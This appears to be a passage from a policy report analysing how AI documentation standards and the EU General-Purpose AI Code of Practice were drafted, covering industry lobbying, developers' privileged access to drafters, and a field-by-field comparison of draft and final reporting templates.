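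In the United States, a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is writing the first text of a documentation standard. It collects suggestions and publishes successive drafts, and will then submit the result to a private standards organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the first full draft, which contains templates for describing datasets and models, was open for comment until 16 September 2026.

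An earlier version, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be required, recommended or informative. This choice could matter more than the list of fields, because readers may learn little from even a complete template if most of its fields are optional. The expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee said that industry lobbying had often limited international standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies a lot of money.

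The responses to NIST's outline reflect different interests. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for standards "grounded in operational realities". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wanted clearer guidance on documenting whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

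NIST expects its drafts to change once a private organisation takes them up, so writing the first draft does not guarantee the government control of the final standard. The affiliations to check are therefore those of the organisation's members. Because NIST's draft is public, anyone will be able to compare it with the final standard and see, for example, whether a required field has become optional.

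The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association funded by its members, has a much simpler structure. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes papers on how developers can organise and describe their safety work. One of these, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, came out in November 2024, eight months before the final EU Code called for such frameworks.

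Regulators may borrow the forum's formats, even though nobody is likely to mistake it for a neutral body. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can then set the draft's structure. An analyst can check whether wording in an official template first appeared in a forum paper. A match would still be weak evidence of influence, since both documents could have taken the wording from an earlier company policy or research paper.

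### Whether industry should have a seat

The European Commission argues that standards need people with detailed technical knowledge, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a serious point, because without developers, drafters might ask for a measurement that no company can make, or define a test that two companies would carry out differently, making their reports hard to compare.

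Opponents reply that companies have a reason to call a rule unworkable when it is merely expensive, and that few other members have the experience to contradict them. Companies also have more time and money for meetings. Of the four interest groups that the EU funds, the trade union confederation receives about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, and the consumer body €1.37 million. These groups have some influence, since the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, but the environmental group mostly just follows the work on AI.

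The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that industry members do less harm when others on the committee can recognise a self-serving definition. Companies could still advise on drafts and test individual fields, while people with no stake in the answers do the final editing. Publishing each member's employer, and each consultant's clients, would make it easier to check who has a stake. As in Ramanna's thin markets, it is difficult to find enough independent people who understand the subject.

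The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes an academic report that proposes a second route, in which the Commission would write common specifications through a more open process. A committee with a large industry membership would then no longer write the text, but the Commission would still need developers to tell it what they can measure.

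## Tracing who had access to the drafting of the EU Code of Practice

AI developers had more meetings with the drafters of the Code of Practice than most other participants did, although they did not write it. The European Commission published enough about the process to show who could speak at each stage, who could only comment in writing and who met the drafters separately. It is much harder to tell whether this access changed the text.

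### From the first workshop to the final text

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the opening statement in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance for models with systemic risk. Companies, academics and campaigners who wanted to take part had to sign up by 25 August 2024, according to the European Commission.

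Developers met the chairs before there was a draft. The chairs planned to question them at a workshop on 23 October 2024, partly about their answers to that summer's consultation. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), developers got separate meetings because they are the Code's main addressees. People at the workshop could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the AI Office promised to give all other participants high-level minutes.

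The first draft followed three weeks later. It drew on the consultation and this workshop, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. By then developers had discussed its content with the chairs, while most other participants had only answered the consultation in writing. If the Code resembles the SEC rules that Downing and colleagues studied, this early access may have mattered more than any later workshop.

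After each draft, all participants could attend working group meetings and send written comments, and developers met the chairs again. The chairs also met representatives of the member states. In the second round, the developers' workshop took place in the week after the deadline for written comments, so they could make their case later than most other participants.

Participants sent their last comments in March 2025, and the chairs then finished the text without another round of feedback. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, write that near the end of the process, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and showed the latest version only to them. Nemitz is a former Commission director, Oueslati works at the non-profit The Future Society, and both want a strict Code. If they are right, no other group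 could answer the companies' objections to the final wording.

The table combines these accounts with dates from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

| Stage | All participants | Developers separately | Others separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Consultation; opening meeting on 30 September 2024 | Workshop on 23 October | None announced |
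| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Meetings on 18–22 November; 354 written submissions | Workshops | Member states and European Parliament |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Meetings on 13–17 January; written comments until 15 January | Workshops in the week of 20 January | Member states |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Meetings from 17 March; written comments until 30 March | Workshops in the week of 24 March | Member states; civil society |
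| Final text, 10 July 2025 | No further comments | Bilateral meetings and early access to the text, according to Nemitz and Oueslati | Unknown |

### The campaigners' investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory, which also investigated JTC 21, examined the drafting of the Code with LobbyControl, a German lobbying watchdog. They published their findings on 30 April 2025, before the final text was ready. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* relies on interviews with participants, some anonymous, and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments.

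The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the drafting. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, were nearly half of those it reportedly invited to the developers' workshops, which puts the total at a little over 30. The other 350 or so had no access to these workshops, and sources told the investigators that the AI Office had not distributed the promised minutes.

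Participants in the working group meetings had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and could vote for each other's questions. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not type comments or unmute themselves, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. Those who wanted to speak about a document had to apply for a slot, and the deadline could pass before they had seen the document. The Commission's statement that participants gave "verbal feedback" may therefore be true only of those who got a slot.

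Participants also had trouble finding allies. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants, did not receive one, and wrote down the names that appeared on the screen instead. This is a problem for the theory that competing lobbies balance out, because groups cannot combine their pressure without knowing who else is taking part.

Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights group, told the investigators that by then the organisers would consider only minor changes.

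The AI Office also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting. All three had ties to developers. Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charges €15,000 to €30,000 a year for membership.

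According to insiders, the contractors mostly organised meetings and collected questions, but they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. The summaries are the main concern because, with more than 300 submissions per draft, a chair might see some arguments only in a contractor's summary. The investigators did not report any slanted summaries. Researchers could check the summaries against the original comments if the Commission released both. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may still be a political problem.

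Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His second claim is true of the written surveys but hard to reconcile with workshops that the Commission had reserved for developers.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed developers. Developers did make up only about 8% of the approved organisations, but they had far more direct contact with the chairs than the rest.

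Both groups behind the investigation campaign against corporate lobbying, and some of their sources wanted a different Code. The European Writers' Council, for example, which publicised the investigation in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), represents authors who want to know which books developers trained on. The Commission itself announced the separate workshops, but the claims about missing minutes and avoided questions come from interviews and deserve more caution. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some other participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily.

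### Why discrimination became an optional risk

The investigation's most specific claim is about the list of risks that developers must assess. The second draft named five that signatories had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Such discrimination could occur if many organisations used a biased model to make important decisions about people. Developers only had to consider the risks on a second list.

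Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their lobby papers to argue that discrimination belonged on the list of optional risks. The chairs made this change in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which kept four mandatory risks and gave "risk to non-discrimination" as one of several examples of optional ones. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, developers would now have to check for this risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, and they would largely decide for themselves whether it was.

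The change between the second and third drafts affects what the AI Office learns. Under the second draft, a Model Report would have contained the results of a discrimination assessment, but under the third, a developer could leave the subject out as long as the report documented how the developer had selected its risks.

The identical wording is strong evidence that the companies coordinated or copied a common source, such as a trade association's paper, so an analyst should count the two papers as one request. The wording is no evidence that the chairs listened to the companies. The companies had sent the papers to national governments, whose representatives met the chairs in January. The request could have reached the chairs through a government or directly at a developers' workshop.

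The chairs may also have had a legal reason. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits this definition poorly, because much weaker models can discriminate too. Even the second draft traced this risk to models' "propensities", or tendencies, whereas the other four risks depend more clearly on what a model can do.

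In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objects that this reading is narrow and points out that the Act's own introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. In comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) had asked the chairs to broaden the category by dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal". The chairs refused CDT's request and did what Google and Microsoft wanted.

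In a note in the second draft, the AI Office had suggested that its own guidelines might be a better place for the list, because developers who do not sign the Code need the same definition of systemic risk. But the suggestion applied to the whole list, so it does not explain why discrimination was the only one of the five to be removed.

The chairs gave another reason in the third draft. They considered some of the dropped risks serious but thought that other laws, including the AI Act's rules on AI systems and the EU's data protection law, dealt with them better. This is plausible for software that screens job applicants, which the Act already regulates as high-risk. But the Act's duties for such software fall mainly on the company that builds it, and that company may be unable to find or fix a bias in someone else's model. The second draft had included discrimination partly because one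 model could pass it on to many products, and the chairs' explanation does not address that argument.

The legal explanation is at least as convincing as lobbying, and both could be true. The companies' papers also argued that the Code went beyond the AI Act, and the chairs may have accepted the request because it had a reasonable legal basis. The chairs also strengthened part of the draft. After several participants asked for a longer period, the chairs extended how long developers must keep records of serious incidents from 12 to 36 months.

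Three kinds of records would help to settle the question:

- the AI Office's legal advice to the chairs, because advice to read the definition narrowly that predates the companies' papers would weaken the case for lobbying
- minutes of the January meetings, which might show a government repeating the companies' wording
- the 336 submissions on the second draft, which would show who else asked for the change

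Even these records would explain only one change. The investigation does not list the companies' unsuccessful requests, so nobody can calculate from it how often their requests succeeded.

### Threats not to sign and pressure from Washington

Developers and governments also applied pressure outside the working groups. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Corporate Europe Observatory instead describes a conditional threat, in which Meta's top lobbyist demanded significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. A week after the two companies' criticism, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

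In April, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The mission called the Code too burdensome and urged the EU to pause the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report that the investigators cite. The letter arrived after the third draft, so it could not have caused the change on discrimination. It could have influenced only the final text or its delay beyond the 2 May deadline.

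The Code came out on 10 July. A day later, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign it and OpenAI was still studying it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals "than where it began", but that Google still had concerns. This suggests that the text had moved in Google's direction overall, but it does not show which changes Google had obtained.

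Meta carried out its threat, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, even though that chapter contains the heaviest duties. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. xAI's choice fits this account, although the company may have had other reasons.

The copyright chapter also helps test the idea that fields without organised users end up weaker. Rights holders were well organised and followed this chapter closely, yet the chairs still softened it. The second draft required developers to carry out copyright due diligence on datasets they got from others, but the third required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. Organised users were therefore not enough to protect a chapter that developers could refuse to sign, although the chairs might have conceded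 more without them.

### Why a voluntary code gives developers more leverage

Suppose a developer deciding whether to sign the Code expects to spend €10 million complying through it and €12 million proving compliance by its own methods. The drafters can add requirements that cost the developer up to €2 million before refusing to sign becomes cheaper. Because the drafters do not know these figures, the developer may threaten not to sign long before that point.

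A listed company can lobby against an accounting standard, but the standards board can adopt it without the company's agreement, and the company must then follow it or give up its listing.

Industry lawyers pointed out this leverage before drafting began. In *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, Padova and Thess (2024) warned that developers might rely on their own compliance methods if the Code and its drafting process were not attractive. They also asked the AI Office to separate developers' input clearly from everyone else's.

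Other participants could leave too, but their departure mattered much less to the drafters. The process continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the developers' signatures the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede enough to get those signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argue that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large technology companies signed it.

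The Commission can reduce this leverage by giving developers more reason to sign. It has promised closer scrutiny of developers that do not sign. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) describes two stronger options. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may write common rules for all developers. It may also give a code "general validity", which could make it binding on companies that never signed, although the Act does not define the term. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to adopt the Code, in a stricter version if necessary, even without the companies' signatures.

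These powers are somewhat like the SEC's authority to write accounting rules itself. But they help the drafters only if developers believe the Commission would use them, and in early 2025 the Commission was publicly promising to reduce burdens on business.

### Who interprets the Code after adoption

Developers can still influence how the Code is applied now that the text is final, because someone has to decide what its broader commitments require. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined. The Taskforce can comment on guidance documents, in addition to any public consultation, and may gather views from other groups.

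This gives developers regular meetings with their regulator, which rights holders and safety researchers do not have. The taskforce is more transparent than the drafting workshops in one respect, because the AI Office has published a list of participants and committed to registering meetings. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) dates the fourth meeting to 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Members discussed how to carry out specific measures in the safety and copyright chapters.

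The Commission also publishes reports that interpret the Code. In October 2026, it released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under the Code, companies assign four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe in their Safety and Security Framework who holds them. The report analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and produces a detailed checklist.

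If companies organise their Frameworks around such a checklist, it will work much like a reporting template, even though it never went through the Code's drafting rounds. An analyst should therefore find out who wrote the checklist and whether developers or other groups commented on earlier versions.

Developers will keep some bargaining power when the Code changes, because the European Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version, and a company that dislikes a new requirement can decline. The AI Office has more freedom in the questions it asks under its own legal powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Comparing those requests with the minutes of the July Taskforce meeting could show whether the Office expects more detail than it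 had led signatories to believe.

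## Comparing drafts of the EU templates field by field

Access to the drafters matters only if it changed the text. An analyst can look for changes by comparing two versions of a template and recording what happened to each field. This produces a full list of changes, including ones that no campaigner or journalist noticed, but it does not explain why a field changed.

### How to compare two versions

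The first step is to split both versions into the smallest items a developer could answer separately, since one box on a form may hold several. For example, the architecture field in the third draft of the Model Documentation Form combined a 20-word description for all models with a detailed description only for models with systemic risk. An analyst who counted this as one field would record it as kept, although the final form does not include the detailed description.

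The analyst then matches each old item with its closest equivalent in the new version and marks it as kept, dropped, moved, merged, widened, narrowed, less precise or restricted to fewer recipients. Repeating the comparison from the new version to the old helps catch additions, which are otherwise easy to miss.

Before marking an item as dropped, the analyst should search every other document that the same reader receives. How the reader gets that document also matters, because an item becomes less visible when it moves from a report that companies must send to a file that the regulator has to request, just as stock option costs are less visible in a footnote. The rules for the form, such as how long companies must keep it, can also change.

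The last step is to look for someone who asked for each change before it happened, and for any reason the drafters gave.

### The Model Documentation Form

The form first appeared in the third draft of the Code, which the European Commission published in March 2025. The final version by Oliver and Bommasani followed in July. The comparison therefore covers only the last round of drafting, and any influence before March would already be in the third draft.

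Split into separate items, the draft form has 45, of which 40 apply to all models and five only to models with systemic risk.

| What happened | Items in the third draft | Items in the final form |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with at most minor changes | 26 | 26 |
| Merged without losing content | 4 | 2 |
| Merged and narrowed | 2 | 1 |
| Narrowed | 2 | 2 |
| Widened | 3 | 3 |
| Less precise version for national authorities | 3 | 3 |
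| Removed from the form | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **45** | **37** |

No item in the final form is entirely new. Some of the table's labels are judgement calls. For instance, the drafters removed a checkbox for data that people had created or annotated for the developer, but the item is labelled as kept because developers must still describe how they annotated data.

Two of the mergers look harmless. One combined the model's name and the name of its family into a single field, which now also lists the publicly available versions. The other moved the relevance of different parameters from its own field into the description of the training process, whose recommended length grew from 200 to 400 words. Developers therefore have more room to explain their training, but some of it is for the material on parameters.

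The third merger lost some content. The draft had one field on how developers dealt with illegal or harmful content in their data, with a recommended 300 words, and another on personal data, with 200. The final form replaced both with a single 400-word field on detecting "unsuitable data sources", judged by the model's intended uses. It mentions personal data only as an example, and only where it leads to unlawful processing. A developer that believes it processed personal data lawfully may therefore say nothing about how much it removed. The field also now covers measures to "detect" a problem rather than "address" it, so a developer could describe its filter without explaining what it did with the material the filter found.

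The two narrowed fields concern a model's origins and its distribution. The draft required developers to list every general-purpose model that theirs "builds upon" and to attach or link to its documentation if they could. In the final form, they list only models that they modified or fine-tuned and that had already been placed on the market, which excludes unreleased in-house models. The draft also required them to list every channel through which outsiders could access the model, but the final form covers only channels in the EU market.

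Three descriptions of data became broader and now explicitly cover testing and validation data as well as training data. This is useful because test answers in the training data can inflate a model's score. One of the three no longer includes a question about which of the developer's products had supplied user data, but the developer must now describe these products in general terms in the public summary of training content. A question about how the developer acquired the rights to its data moved to a neighbouring field.

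The three fields with a less precise version are training compute, training time and the number of data points. In the draft, each had the same figure for every recipient. The AI Office still gets that level of detail, but national authorities now get compute to an order of magnitude, data points to one significant figure instead of two, and training time as one of four ranges, such as three to six months.

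The AI Office also gets the number of days that the developer used each type of chip, which lets it check the compute figure. The European Commission's form gives the example of 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 days on the newer H100. At full speed, an A100 performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and an H100 about 9.9 × 10¹⁴, so over those days the chips could perform at most about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer used 40% of this capacity, the true figure is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the AI Office would have reason to question a reported 5 × 10²⁴. A national authority that knows only "10²⁵" and "three to six months" cannot do this calculation, but that matters little if the AI Office does it.

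The rules around the form changed in both directions:

- **Format:** developers no longer have to use the form, as long as they document the same information. This could make reports harder to compare.
- **Storage:** the ten years for which developers must keep old versions now start when they release the model, not when they withdraw it. If a company releases a model in 2026 and withdraws it in 2030, it may delete the records in 2036 instead of 2040.
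- **Deadline:** developers now normally have 14 days to answer a downstream provider's request for more information. The draft only said that they should act "in a timely manner".

Two limits stayed the same across the drafts. Authorities see the form only if the AI Office requests it, and the Code encourages developers to publish parts of it but does not require them to. These limits are easy to miss when comparing drafts because there is no change to record, but they may matter more than most of the changes in the table.

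### Where the systemic-risk items went

The five items dropped from the form covered a detailed description of the model's architecture, the wider system around the model, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), other evaluations, and adaptations such as fine-tuning. Oliver and Bommasani's chapter refers readers to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter, which lists documentation that developers must keep and give the AI Office on request. Some of the content is also in the Model Report, which developers send without being asked. The final text of the safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, shows what happened to each item.

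| Item in the draft form | In the Model Report | In the documentation on request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model architecture | High-level description | Detailed description | Moved |
| System architecture | No specific item | Detailed description, as far as the developer knows | Moved |
| Adversarial testing | Covered as a type of evaluation | Covered as a type of evaluation | Moved, but no longer named |
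| Evaluation | Methods and all results relevant to systemic risk | Detailed description of evaluations under the safety chapter | Mostly moved |
| Model adaptations | High-level description of training; all safety measures | Detailed description of safety measures | Partly dropped |

The drafters moved items from the block elsewhere rather than simply deleting them, which a comparison of the two forms alone would not show. The AI Office is no worse off with the items now in documentation it can request, because it would have had to request the draft form anyway. It is better off with evaluation results that it receives automatically. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, has also committed to keeping this documentation.

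The draft's evaluation field covered any evaluation strategy not already in the Model Report, including how the developer identified the model's limitations. The new version covers only evaluations under the safety chapter, which are about systemic risk, so a test of how often a model invents legal citations might fall outside it.

The other gap is fine-tuning for purposes other than safety. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests must describe this in detail as a safety measure. But if it fine-tunes the model to write better software, which could also make it better at cyberattacks, it only has to describe the training in general terms. Annex XI of the AI Act still requires a detailed description of such adaptations, but no item in the Code repeats this requirement.

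### What changed in the Model Report

In the final Model Report, a developer describes the model, how it was trained and how people are expected to use it. The developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and which conditions would undermine that conclusion. It then sets out the risks it identified, its evaluation results, its safety and security measures, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers.

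The biggest addition since the third draft is a requirement to provide raw evidence. Developers must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These can show the Office, for example, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer. But five samples can miss such refusals. If refusals affected 20% of attempts, five random samples would contain none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 10%, they would contain none 59% of the time, so the right to ask for more is important.

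The final text also strengthened the report by replacing "e.g." with "including". The third draft required developers to specify how they intend the model to behave, "e.g." by listing topics on which it should refuse instructions. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the former examples are now compulsory. The drafters also added the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a user's first message, to the list.

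The final Code also dropped some explanations of evaluations from the Model Report. The third draft would have required all but small and medium-sized companies to explain in the report why each evaluation was state-of-the-art, how far others could reproduce it, and how far they could rely on it outside the test setting. All companies would also have had to point out where they had used less rigorous methods and why. The final Code still requires rigorous evaluations, but developers only have to keep their reasons for choosing a method in case the AI Office asks, and they do not have to collect them in one place. The Office therefore gets more material for judging an evaluation, but less of the developer's own account of its weaknesses.

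Comparing two versions may not be enough to show how a rule changed, as the rule on updates illustrates. According to the European Commission's third draft, some stakeholders had read the second draft as requiring an update at least every six months. The third draft required one only after a material change. The final text has both rules, but limits the six-month one to a developer's most capable models. It therefore partly restored an old burden on developers, which would look new to someone who compared the final text only with the third draft.

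#### Outside evaluation

Both the third draft and the final text require developers to have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release, unless it is similarly safe to an existing one. The third draft gave developers until 2 November 2025 to comply, because stakeholders had said there were too few capable evaluators. The final text has no grace period, and it suggests keeping the public call for evaluators open for 20 business days instead of two weeks. In both versions, a developer that finds no qualified evaluator may still release the model, but must take the added uncertainty into account.

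However, the outsiders' task narrowed between the third draft, which called for independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", and the final text, which mentions only model evaluations. Outsiders must test the model, but nobody independent has to check whether the developer drew the right conclusions from the tests.

After releasing a model, developers must give outside researchers free access to it, including a version with few safeguards. The final text adds access to the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, but exempts models that are similarly safe to existing ones. It also lets developers delay publication of the researchers' findings by up to 30 business days (about six weeks), instead of 30 days. The third draft required an updated Model Report to include new reports from these researchers, but the final text requires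 only reports from evaluators who took part in the developer's formal assessment.

#### The report that disappeared

The largest loss between drafts is the "adequacy assessment," a separate document that the drafters removed and that does not appear in a comparison of the Model Report alone. Developers have to notify the AI Office when a model meets or will meet the conditions for systemic risk. The third draft would have required them to send this document within four weeks of that notification. The assessment would have contained forecasts of the model's capabilities, any risk results so far, the planned safety measures, and the risks that could arise during development.

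The final Code has no equivalent for individual models. Developers assess their general Framework at least once a year, but no measure requires them to send that assessment to the AI Office. Some forecasting remains, since the Framework includes estimates of when the company will reach a higher level of risk and the Model Report looks six months ahead. But the Office may now receive its first detailed safety information about a model on the day of release or later. This matters most for risks that arise while a company is developing a model and using it internally.

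### The public summary of training content

The European Commission itself wrote the template for the public summary, so no developer could weaken it by refusing to sign. The AI Office (2025) presented an outline in January, which the law firm Slaughter and May and an article on Mondaq also describe. The Commission published the final version in July in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

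| Subject | January outline | Final template |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | Size for each type of content, such as the number of tokens for text | One of three ranges for each type |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Size for each type | Whether the developer has such licences, and for which types |
| Other private datasets | Size, number of datasets, and a list of those above 5% of the category | Names of the main datasets if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
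| Scraped data | Size, crawlers, period, and the top 10% of domains for each type | Crawlers, period, and the top 10% of domains across all types |
| Rights holders' opt-outs | Measures during collection and removal of data afterwards | Measures before and during collection |

The ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a 10,000-fold difference.

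The share of domains that large companies must list stayed at 10% between January and July, but the way they calculate it changed. The January version would have required a separate list for each type of content, such as text or images. The final template has one list, ranked by the size of the scraped content "in a representative manner across all modalities". *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that it is unclear whether the 10% applies to each type or to the total, and that the vagueness could encourage companies to disclose less.

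Suppose a developer scrapes one gigabyte from each of 900 text sites and 1,000 gigabytes from each of 100 video sites. If it ranks the two types separately, it names 90 text sites and 10 video sites, but if it ranks all the sites by gigabytes in a single list, it names all 100 video sites and no text sites. The words "in a representative manner" should rule out the single list, but the template does not explain how to combine the types.

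In a blueprint from September 2024, the non-profit Open Future (2024) asked for a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of content. The January outline had a higher percentage but no weights, and the final template has no weights either. Readers can therefore learn that a developer scraped a site but not how much the developer took from it. In *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), Open Future welcomed the outline for reflecting several of its suggestions but said that it fell short in other respects.

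Rights holders can opt out of data mining by reserving their works, but a developer may discover a reservation only after it has collected the data. According to Slaughter and May, the outline included steps to remove such works after collection, whereas the final template covers only what the developer did before and during collection. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* also notes that developers do not have to disclose how they filtered scraped material to exclude reserved works. It adds that a summary this general is more useful for licensing deals with large publishers than for individual creators.

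### Who asked for the changes

The summary has one of the clearest matches between a request and a change. Developers had opposed disclosing the exact composition of their data. The January outline would have revealed much of it by letting readers compare the sizes of the licensed, private and scraped data. In the final template, developers report size only as a total. The Commission says it made the change to protect trade secrets, after comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers and rights holders.

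This sequence fits the view that developers got what they wanted. But the Commission may have reached the same conclusion without them, because the AI Act's introductory text also calls for a summary that protects trade secrets and is not "technically detailed".

The adequacy assessments are another fairly clear case. In the third draft, the drafters noted that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" thought the second draft's assessments required too much paperwork for too little gain in safety. They simplified the process and said they would streamline it further. The final text no longer includes the model-specific assessment.

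Most other changes cannot be traced this way. In the third draft of the safety chapter, the drafters noted what they had changed and why, but they usually attributed requests only to "stakeholders", and the final chapter has no notes. For the Model Documentation Form, the obvious place to look is the feedback on the third draft, but it is unpublished, so nobody outside the process can tell whether a developer, a government or the drafters proposed the less precise figures for national authorities. The draft form already included a range alongside the exact figure for a model's size, so the drafters may have extended their own idea.

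### When dropping a field is an improvement

The form shrank from 45 items to 37, but the item count is a poor measure of how much substance it lost. Two of the eight items disappeared through harmless mergers, one through a merger that lost some content, and five mostly moved to other documents. The two narrowed fields lost more information than the harmless mergers did, but narrowing them didn't change the count.

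Removing a field is usually sound if the same reader gets the information elsewhere, at the same time and in the same detail. It can also be sound if nobody would use the answer. The Commission asks little about licensed data because the rights holders concerned signed the licences and already know about them. That reason is weaker for researchers and the public, who were not parties to the licences.

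Sometimes a field is worth dropping because companies could satisfy it without achieving its purpose. The second draft of the Code contained key performance indicators, specific measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments. The drafters removed them all from the third draft and, according to the European Commission, "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. In the part on monitoring models after release, they explained that the indicators were inflexible and that companies could game them. The concern is reasonable, but removing the indicators leaves the AI Office more dependent on what developers write in their reports.

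Under the second draft, developers would have documented how many businesses and individuals use a model, which can help the AI Office decide whether to classify the model as posing systemic risk. The drafters dropped this item because the AI Act does not require it and because developers of proprietary models probably record the numbers anyway. The second reason also supports keeping the item, since a company that already has the numbers would need very little time to report them.

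## Testing whether the fields ask for safety-relevant information

Even if no fields are removed during drafting, a template may still leave a regulator unable to judge whether a model is dangerous. To test the fields, an analyst can start with the decisions the regulator may have to make and work out which facts would change them.

### From decisions to facts

The AI Office does not license models, so most of its decisions come after a company has released one. The European Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the Office prefers to start with informal talks. If these are not enough, it can test a model, demand a fix, restrict or recall the model, or fine the company.

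| Decision | Facts that could change it |
|---|---|
| Leave the model on the market | How much it helps with a serious attack; how easily users get past its safeguards |
| Test the model | Results that conflict with other evidence; signs that the company made little effort to bring out dangerous abilities |
| Demand a fix | Which safeguard failed, how often, and what the company has changed since |
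| Restrict or recall the model | Whether harm is continuing; whether a fix would come soon enough |
| Fine the company | What its staff knew, and when |

A fact is safety-relevant if it could change one of these decisions. Suppose the AI Office thinks there is a 3% chance that a model's safeguards have a flaw that would cause €20 million of harm. An inspection would prevent the harm but costs €1 million. The expected harm is 3% × €20 million = €0.6 million, so the inspection isn't worth its cost.

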